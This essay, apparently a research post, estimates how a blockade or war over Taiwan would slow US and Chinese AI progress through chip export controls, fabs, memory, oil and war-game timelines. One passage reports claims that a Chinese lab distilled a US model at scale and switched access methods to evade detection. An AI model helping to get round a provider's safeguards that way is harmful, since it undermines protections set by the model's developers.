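If China has about 10 percent of the world's installed AI compute, it has the equivalent of 3 to 4 million H100s. Some of these are Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Since January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, the US government has reviewed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case instead of rejecting them by default. It still bans sales of the newer Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

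Smugglers bring in other chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Chinese companies may also have obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026).

Renting Nvidia chips was easier than smuggling them, because American law did not stop a Chinese company from using them in someone else's data center abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Thailand, probably for training, and had acquired servers containing them (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He considered this a breach of export rules. By November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for more chips in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access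 to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this kind of renting. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance and applies jointly to data centers networked to work as one. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

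An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so training it on an assumed 40 trillion tokens would take

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Running at 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than two and a half years to do this. The limit therefore allows small experiments but not the training of a leading model.

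Other parts of the rule make evasion harder by requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt.

Moonshot responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would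 progress at most half as fast as before. Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

Others can still use the chips that Chinese labs give up. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are approaching American customers, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent in less than a month. In a war, the United States and its allies could immediately cut off Chinese users and give the same chips to American labs.

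### Making AI chips without the newest machines

China's most advanced foundry is SMIC, which has no EUV machines because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines that print with light of a longer wavelength. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure has a width of about

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process. With λ at 193 nanometers, NA at 1.35 and k at 0.28, the older machines print lines about 40 nanometers wide. EUV machines, with λ at 13.5, NA at 0.33 and k at 0.32, reach about 13.

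SMIC gets finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each additional step takes machine time and can ruin the chip. If each of 30 additional steps ruined 1 percent of chips, the plant would lose 26 percent of its output.

The method has taken SMIC further than American officials expected. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the 7-nanometer SMIC processor in a 2023 Huawei phone, well past the 14- or 16-nanometer limit that export controls were meant to enforce. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a newer Huawei phone had a chip made with a denser SMIC process, though still less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometer process from 2020.

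AI processors are harder to make than phone chips because they are much larger. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's AI processors were usable, up from 20 percent a year earlier. About 80 dies of the size Huawei uses fit on a wafer, and each Ascend 910C processor needs two. At a 40 percent yield, a wafer makes 16 processors. A 910C has roughly 80 percent of an H100's peak speed, so production equal to 500,000 H100s a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month. SMIC can probably spare that many, since outside estimates of its advanced capacity are in the tens of thousands of wafers a month.

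#### Memory is scarcer than processors

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so 500,000 H100 equivalents would take 5 million stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary working memory, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 processors, or the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. CXMT may have done better since, and Huawei has designed its own memory. But Counterpoint attributed the whole HBM market in the second quarter of 2026 to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so Chinese output must still have been very small.

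Stockpiles have hidden this shortage. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Huawei had also obtained about 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Together these were enough for roughly 1.5 million processors. Huawei has probably used most of these parts by now, so they would be little help in a war that began in 2027.

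#### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

A US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei's 2025 output would be no more than 200,000 AI chips, but other estimates run as high as about 800,000. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used the higher figure and still found that Huawei's chips would provide only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. He expected that to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips faster. McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls, but he assumed generous production numbers for Huawei.

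A loss of Taiwan would greatly change that comparison, because Nvidia would lose most of its production while Huawei kept its own. If deliveries of new AI chips to the United States fell to 15 percent of their prewar level, the country would still receive the equivalent of about 2 million H100s a year. That is probably only two to eight times what China could make in the first year of a war.

### What an embargo would stop, and when

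Chinese chip plants depend on foreign suppliers for much more than lithography machines. The times in the table are rough guesses that assume all exporting countries join the embargo.

| Supply | Main source | Likely effect of an embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips abroad | Data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere | Access ends within days |
| New Nvidia chips | Taiwan | Supply stops, except for smuggling |
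| HBM | Domestic production and remaining stocks | Limits output from the start |
| Advanced photoresist | Japan | Output falls after six to 12 months unless Chinese products work |
| Parts and servicing for chipmaking tools | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Output declines after one to two years |
| Chip design software | United States | Little effect for several years |

China has already had some practice running chip plants with less foreign support. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the memory maker YMTC. YMTC's expansion slowed, but it kept producing and later made more advanced chips. The chipmaker SMIC also kept improving its processes. This suggests that Chinese engineers can maintain many of the machines themselves, although Dutch and Japanese suppliers still provided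 some support and China could import many parts.

In a full embargo, engineers would have to make parts or take them from other machines. If 10 percent of a plant's foreign machines failed beyond repair each year, 27 percent would be gone after three years. Output could fall faster, since a plant is limited by whichever machine is in shortest supply. But China has bought far more chipmaking machines than it needs for AI chips, and could take parts from plants that make simpler chips.

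Chinese-made lithography machines could eventually remove much of the problem. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2028 would be too late to help much in the first year or two of a war.

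### Electricity, oil and a naval blockade of China

China would have enough electricity for AI. It gets more than half of its power from coal, mines about nine-tenths of that coal itself, and burns almost no oil for electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system used 2.3 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's equivalent. Enough of this hardware to match 5 million H100s would need about 16 gigawatts, around 1.5 percent of China's average electricity demand.

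Oil is the weak point that a naval blockade would target. The US Navy could stop tankers at the Strait of Malacca and other passages far from China, where fewer Chinese missiles could reach its ships. China imports roughly 11 million barrels a day and had something like 1.2 billion barrels in storage in 2025, although the war in Iran may have reduced this. If a blockade stopped 10 million barrels a day and rationing saved 4 million, the stocks would last

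1,200 / (10 − 4) = 200 days

A fuel shortage would affect data centers among the last, since they need oil mainly for backup generators. It would do more harm by slowing construction, mining and deliveries to chip plants. The shortage and a fall in GDP, which Bloomberg Economics estimates at 11 percent in the first year, would also leave less money for AI, though Beijing could protect a few favored labs.

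A naval blockade could not stop AI chips from reaching China by air or land. One of Nvidia's 72-processor racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so about 20 large cargo flights could carry 100,000 processors, and smugglers could bring smaller numbers overland through Central Asia. Helium could come overland from Russia. The embargo would therefore do more damage to Chinese AI than the blockade, because it would persuade or force suppliers not to sell.

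### Losing the outputs of American models

Chinese labs also save compute through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that growing use of distillation could make American chip controls less effective. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection.

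American labs have become better at blocking it. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards, according to one of the sources in The Business Times. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. If that is true, better design can make up for some of what the lab loses to the safeguards.

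In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips and distillation (training on American models' answers), and war would remove most of it. They think distillation plausibly has a significant influence, but nobody has measured it. Losing it would hurt Chinese labs gradually, since they would keep the answers they already had, and some labs would still reach American models through stolen accounts or foreign intermediaries. The stored answers would become less useful as American models improved.

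### Who would lose more if Taiwan's plants stopped?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that losing Taiwan would hurt the West more than China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make a similar case in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. The American lead depends largely on chips from Taiwan, and they think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of the island before 2030. Beijing could therefore see an attack before then as a way to catch up, although they expect its political aims to matter more.

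The Council on Foreign Relations partly supports this view. In September 2026 it took the proposed Chinese ban on foreign foundries as a sign that China already expects to build its AI industry without TSMC. It also doubts that TSMC's American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. If China needs less from Taiwan every year while the United States still needs nearly everything, China's losses from a blockade would shrink relative to America's.

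The main objection is that China depends on Taiwan too, because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs buy, smuggle and rent. A ban on TSMC making Chinese-designed chips would not change that. If both countries' stocks of AI chips grew 2.5-fold in the year before the war, the United States would have added about 15 million H100 equivalents and China about 2 million. If deliveries then fell to 2.25 million in the United States and 500,000 in China, the United States would lose 85 percent of its annual supply and China about 76 percent. The United States would still be adding over four times as many chips to a stock seven times as large.

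*Superintelligence Strategy* would be right in a long war if Chinese production grew quickly and American production did not. If China made 1 million H100 equivalents in the first year and doubled that every year, while American deliveries stayed at 2.25 million a year, its installed compute would overtake America's in the sixth year, ignoring chip failures. By then, new plants in Arizona should have raised American deliveries. China would also have to keep doubling its output with few foreign tools or parts.

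A peace deal could also improve China's access to advanced chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that, if Taiwan's plants survived, the United States might loosen export controls or let China use TSMC as part of a settlement. American leaders who did not think advanced AI was important might consider this a minor concession.

### The gap after one year and after three

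The earlier estimate implies that an American lab that lost most new chips would progress at about 55 percent of its peacetime pace in the first year and 31 percent in the second. The same method gives 33 percent for the third year if chip deliveries recovered to 40 percent of their prewar level.

The estimates for China start from a stock of 3.5 million H100 equivalents and a lab that rents a third of its compute abroad. Losing the rented chips would set the lab back about five months of compute growth. If it had been dividing its compute evenly between research and customers, it could restore its research compute by moving half of the chips that serve customers to research. After that, its compute would grow only as fast as China's stock. The table gives three cases, each starting with a six-month gap.

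| | Weak production | Middle case | Strong production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese output in the first year, H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Output in later years | Halves each year | Grows 40 percent a year | Doubles each year |
| Progress lost without American outputs and research | A third | A fifth | None |
| Gap after one year, in months of peacetime progress | 10 | 9 | 7 |
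| Gap after three years, in months of peacetime progress | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Time since American models were at China's level, after one year | 15 months | 14 months | 13 months |
| Time since American models were at China's level, after three years | 34 months | 29 months | 12 months |

The figures in the last two rows are larger because American progress would also slow, so the same difference in ability would take longer to cover. In the middle case, the best Chinese model three years into the war would match what American labs had about seven months in. China would then be more than two years behind, though American labs would have covered the same distance in ten months of peace.

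The middle case seems the most likely, with a gap of about nine months of peacetime progress after one year and ten months after three years. Chinese models would keep improving in all three cases, at roughly a fifth to a half of the American peacetime pace. The result depends most on memory, because the strong case needs about 10 million HBM stacks in the first year, five times SemiAnalysis's forecast for CXMT in 2026.

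The estimate assumes that neither country bombs the other's chip plants or steals its best models, and that American labs stay in business. If China stole the weights of a leading American model, it could close most of the gap at once. If AI took over much of AI research, the larger American stock of chips would matter more and the gap would probably grow.

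## Blockade, limited war and protracted war compared

How far a war would set AI back depends mostly on whether Taiwan's chip plants survive and how long they stay cut off. War games offer some evidence on both, but their designers mainly want to know whether China could take the island, and they usually decide in advance when a game will end.

### What the war games found

CSIS, a Washington think tank, has run the best-known public war games. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and dice and combat tables determined the results. In most games the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The fighting left Taiwan without electricity or basic services, so its chip plants would have stopped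 even if no missile hit them.

Most of these games covered three to four weeks of fighting, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. That was long enough to see whether the landing would succeed, but not whether China would then stop fighting.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games about a blockade in 2028. In 21 of them, the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, with limits ranging from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the other five, the players could escalate as they liked, and two ended in general war. Each turn covered a week, and a game ran for 20 weeks, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025).

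Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports on war games in which Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about 10 days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. If no supplies got through, electricity fell to 20 percent of normal by the ninth week, a level at which all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking. American convoys usually kept the island supplied. In one game, electricity fell to 35 percent of normal and later recovered fully, with the loss of over a hundred merchant ships. Some chip plants might therefore restart before a blockade ended.

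Convoys would also involve combat between American and Chinese forces. In wargames without American intervention, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan, and Cancian concludes that the United States would have to fight or accept Taiwan's surrender. A six-month blockade without a wider war is therefore possible but hard to sustain.

### How long the fighting could last

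Neither country could keep up the most intense fighting for long. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* reports that American forces used up some types of long-range missile within a week in several of its war games. Arostegui's *Protracted War against the PRC* (2026), a US Army War College volume, includes a framework by Jerad Harper in which the United States and its allies use up their precision munitions in about four weeks. In that framework, the war becomes protracted between days 30 and 45, and extra production starts to arrive after about six months.

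A computer simulation by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives similar dates. It followed four versions of a war day by day over a year (Greenway and Gustafson 2026, *Executive Summary*). The first 30 to 60 days largely determined how the rest of the war went. American munitions stocks first ran out after about 25 days, according to Heritage's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System*, and industry was unlikely to replace them within a year. The simulation scripted the pace of operations in advance, so it could not show forces slowing down to save weapons.

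Harper's figure of six months for new production looks optimistic for complex missiles. CSIS estimates that expanding a factory takes 18 to 24 months and that some missiles take three years or more to produce.

Both countries plan for a short war. Dobell (2026), in *What a Taiwan war would mean*, summarizes a 2026 assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that China would aim to win within three days, while the United States might need to hold out for only a matter of weeks. These plans are a weak guide to how long a war would last, because RAND reviewed past great-power wars and found that prewar predictions of their length were often wrong.

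Running out of weapons might not end the war either. CNAS's *Rolling the Iron Dice* (2023) argues that two exhausted militaries would leave each other free to rearm and fight again. Greitens (2025), in *Pathways to Protraction*, thinks China could follow a failed landing with a blockade, because Xi Jinping might lose power if he gave up.

RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* describes nine ways a war could become protracted. In one, which the Taipei Times summarizes, the United States responds to a blockade with an airlift larger than the Berlin airlift and stops oil shipments to China. These invented scenarios are evidence that a long war is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

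Intense fighting lasting one to three months seems the most likely course, which fits Bloomberg Economics' guess of a few months. AI development would depend more on when ships and aircraft can safely carry chips out of Taiwan, which could be long after the last major battle.

### A six-month blockade that leaves the plants intact

Suppose China stops nearly all traffic to Taiwan for six months but nobody attacks the chip plants. Bloomberg Economics expects idle plants could take months to resume exports, so assume they need three months after the blockade ends. For those nine months, deliveries of AI chips run at 15 percent of the last prewar year's rate, and then they return to the full prewar rate.

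Three months into a blockade, data center operators are still installing chips that left Taiwan before it began. Share prices have fallen sharply, labs are raising prices to ration their compute, and the US government has cut off remaining chip sales to China. Few researchers have left. Congress may have approved emergency money, but agencies have spent little of it.

Over the first year, deliveries come to 36 percent of the previous year's. Using the installed-compute formula, with the same 2.5-fold peacetime growth and 5 percent failure rate as before, a starting stock of 100 becomes

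95 + 0.36 × 60 ≈ 117

instead of 250. This is a lag of about ten months. The lag is slightly longer than the nine-month stoppage because the plants restart at their old rate, while peacetime production would have grown. Investment has mostly recovered by then, since customers still want AI and chips are arriving again. Chip buyers who ignored years of warnings now have a strong reason to order from plants outside Taiwan.

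If production grows at its old rate after the restart, installed compute is still about nine months behind its peacetime path after five years. Closing that gap would take about twice as many deliveries as that growth would provide. If peacetime growth would have slowed to 1.5-fold a year, about 36 percent more deliveries would be enough, and government-backed plants might supply them.

### A three-month war that destroys the plants

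If American and Chinese forces fought for three months and wrecked Taiwan's chip plants, while South Korea stayed out and kept supplying memory, deliveries would fall to about 15 percent of the prewar rate. They would take five to ten years to recover fully.

For AI labs, the first three months look much like the blockade, although markets fall further and the government quickly restricts Chinese visa holders. The fighting could end at about the time data centers install the last chips shipped before it began.

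After one year, installed compute is 11 to 12 months behind, only slightly worse than in the blockade. Congress is paying to replace missiles and ships and has probably passed a large program for new chip plants. Labs have moved chips from serving customers to research, and some weaker labs have sold themselves to cloud companies.

The blockade and the war differ much more after five years. Wartime labs have 1.4 to 2.2 times the compute they started with. In peacetime they would have had 7.6 times as much if compute grew 1.5-fold a year, or 98 times if it grew 2.5-fold. Either way, they are three to four and a half years behind where they would have been in peacetime. The pressure to fund new plants may also have eased, because the emergency ended long before most of them opened.

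### A three-year war that also cuts Korean supply

In the longest case, fighting or an armed standoff lasts three years, Taiwan's plants are gone, and Korean memory no longer reaches American chip companies. Deliveries run at 5 to 15 percent of the prewar rate until the war ends.

Three months in, a protracted war affects labs in almost the same way as a shorter one. By the end of the first year, the US government is rationing chips, has barred many Chinese citizens from frontier work, and is restricting what labs publish. It may also be pooling the labs' chips in a national program. The loss of Korean memory chips does most of its harm later, once new chip-packaging plants open.

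After three years the country has about as many working AI chips as it had at the start, so it has lost almost exactly three years of compute growth. By then, defense spending could have risen to 9 to 14 percent of GDP, the levels reached in the Vietnam and Korean wars. Plants the government ordered in the first year are opening. In the fifth year, chip deliveries reach 25 to 100 percent of the prewar rate.

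### The three cases side by side

The table gives rough ranges for the United States. Compute lag is how far installed compute is behind its peacetime path, measured in time, and progress lag is the same for a leading lab's effective compute. The progress figures use the earlier estimate for a lab that moves half of its inference chips to research, and they include the effect of losing Chinese-born staff.

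| | Six-month blockade | Three-month war | Three-year war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chip deliveries, share of last prewar year | 15–50% | 10–20% | 5–15% |
| Peak defense budget, share of GDP (assumed) | 3–5% | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Research work lost with Chinese-born staff | 0–6% | 4–27% | 17–27% |
| Compute lag after three months | 0–3 months | 0–3 months | 0–3 months |
| Compute lag after one year | 9–12 months | 11–12 months | 11–12 months |
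| Compute lag after five years | 7–12 months | 3–4½ years | 3½–5 years |
| Progress lag after one year | 4–6 months | 5–7 months | 6–7 months |
| Progress lag after five years | 2–12 months | 8 months–4 years | 1–4 years |

The blockade figures include one to six months for the plants to restart. The limited and protracted wars give similar results because losing the plants matters far more than how long the fighting lasts.

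Most of the spread in the last row comes from uncertainty about AI. The low figure applies if compute growth would have slowed to 1.5-fold a year in peacetime and better methods keep tripling efficiency every year without more chips. The high figure applies if compute growth would have continued at its recent pace and new methods depend on having more chips for experiments. Forecasters who agree about the war could therefore still disagree by three years about its effect on AI development.

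### Why the losses come before the gains

A war would close shipping lanes in a day, and the backlog of undelivered chips would run out within about six months. Budgets would take longer to change, and factories would take the longest.

The Iran war is a recent example involving missiles. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in 39 days, and the Navy asked for 785 more in its 2027 budget. According to Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, the first of these should arrive in March 2030 because production takes 34 months, and the problem now is time rather than money.

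Chip plants are similar. If Congress approved the money six months after a war started and a plant took two to three years to build, production would begin two and a half to three and a half years after the start of the war. A three-month war would have been over for more than two years by then, and the plant's future would depend on a peacetime Congress and on customers who might prefer cheaper chips. In a three-year war, the plant would open at about the time the fighting ended, when the government still had a wartime budget and a strong interest in using the plant.

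A short war may therefore bring only delay, while a long one could bring delay followed by rapid, government-funded growth. Suppose that after the three-year war, deliveries return to the prewar rate in year five and then grow 2.5-fold a year. If peacetime growth would have slowed to 1.5-fold a year, installed compute catches up with its no-war level about nine years after the war began, but if peacetime growth would have stayed at 2.5-fold, it never does.

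### What could follow the fighting

A long or inconclusive war would most likely be followed by an AI arms race. *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* (Priebe, Frederick and colleagues, 2023) examines the aftermath of four hypothetical wars. An American victory could leave the defeated country more hostile and push China and Russia closer together, while an unclear result could raise the risk of a quick return to fighting. In either case, both governments would have reason to keep spending on military AI. Once chips were available again, that spending could speed up development.

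#### A settlement over chips

Harper expects a war between two nuclear powers to end in a negotiated settlement, which could include access to chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China might also seek this access before a full war, by blockading Taiwan or seizing some of its outlying islands. Cancian recommends preparing offers that would let Beijing claim victory without winning anything substantial, but access to TSMC would be a much larger concession than that.

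Such a concession would mostly affect the gap between the two countries. Suppose a settlement raised China's share of new AI chips from 10 to 20 percent and reduced everyone else's in proportion. American deliveries would fall by about a ninth, equal to six or seven weeks of growth, while China's would double, equal to nine months of growth. If the war had destroyed the plants, China would more likely ask for ASML's machines, which would take years to produce results but could eventually increase the world's supply of chips.

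The United States might be negotiating from a weak position. According to Fox News, US forces in the Heritage simulation became unable to continue fighting in less than half the time Chinese forces did. But the result relies on uncertain figures for Chinese stockpiles, and it comes from a report arguing that US forces need more supplies.

#### A negotiated limit on AI

A frightening war could also lead to limits on AI, especially if an AI system had caused an accident or nearly triggered nuclear escalation. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test. Limits on new AI chips might be easier to verify than before the war, because only a few plants would be making them.

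But the two Cold War rivals had avoided fighting each other. Governments that had just spent months attacking each other's networks would be reluctant to let inspectors into their data centers, and neither could be sure that the other had declared all its existing chips. The chance of a serious limit within five years of a war is probably below one in ten. If one were adopted, the slowdown would continue even after chip production recovered.

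### When acceleration could win

A conflict is most likely to speed up AI if it is a blockade that lasts only a few weeks. If the blockade stopped chip production for three months in total, installed compute would fall about three months behind. Catching up within five years would take 11 percent more chip deliveries if peacetime growth would have slowed to 1.5-fold a year, or 26 percent more if it would have stayed at 2.5-fold. Frightened governments and chip buyers might pay for the extra chips. But chipmakers would already have been expanding as fast as they could before the blockade, so the chance that AI would be ahead of its peacetime path after five years is perhaps one in four.

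In a longer war, a national program could temporarily put the best model ahead of where it would have been in peacetime. Pooling the leading labs' chips would give one developer up to 11 months' worth of compute growth, but each year without Taiwan's chips would take away about the same amount, so the advantage would last about a year at most. The government would start such a program in perhaps one protracted war in three, but it would rarely have time to do so in a three-month war.

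A protracted war would lastingly accelerate AI development only if growth would have slowed without the war, new plants opened quickly, and governments kept spending for years after the fighting. Even if each condition had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three would be only one in eight. It is probably lower after a three-month war that destroyed the plants, since the government would have less reason to keep spending.

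If AI systems could improve themselves on existing chips, any of these wars would slow AI development less. Development would still be faster in peacetime, because the same systems would have more chips.
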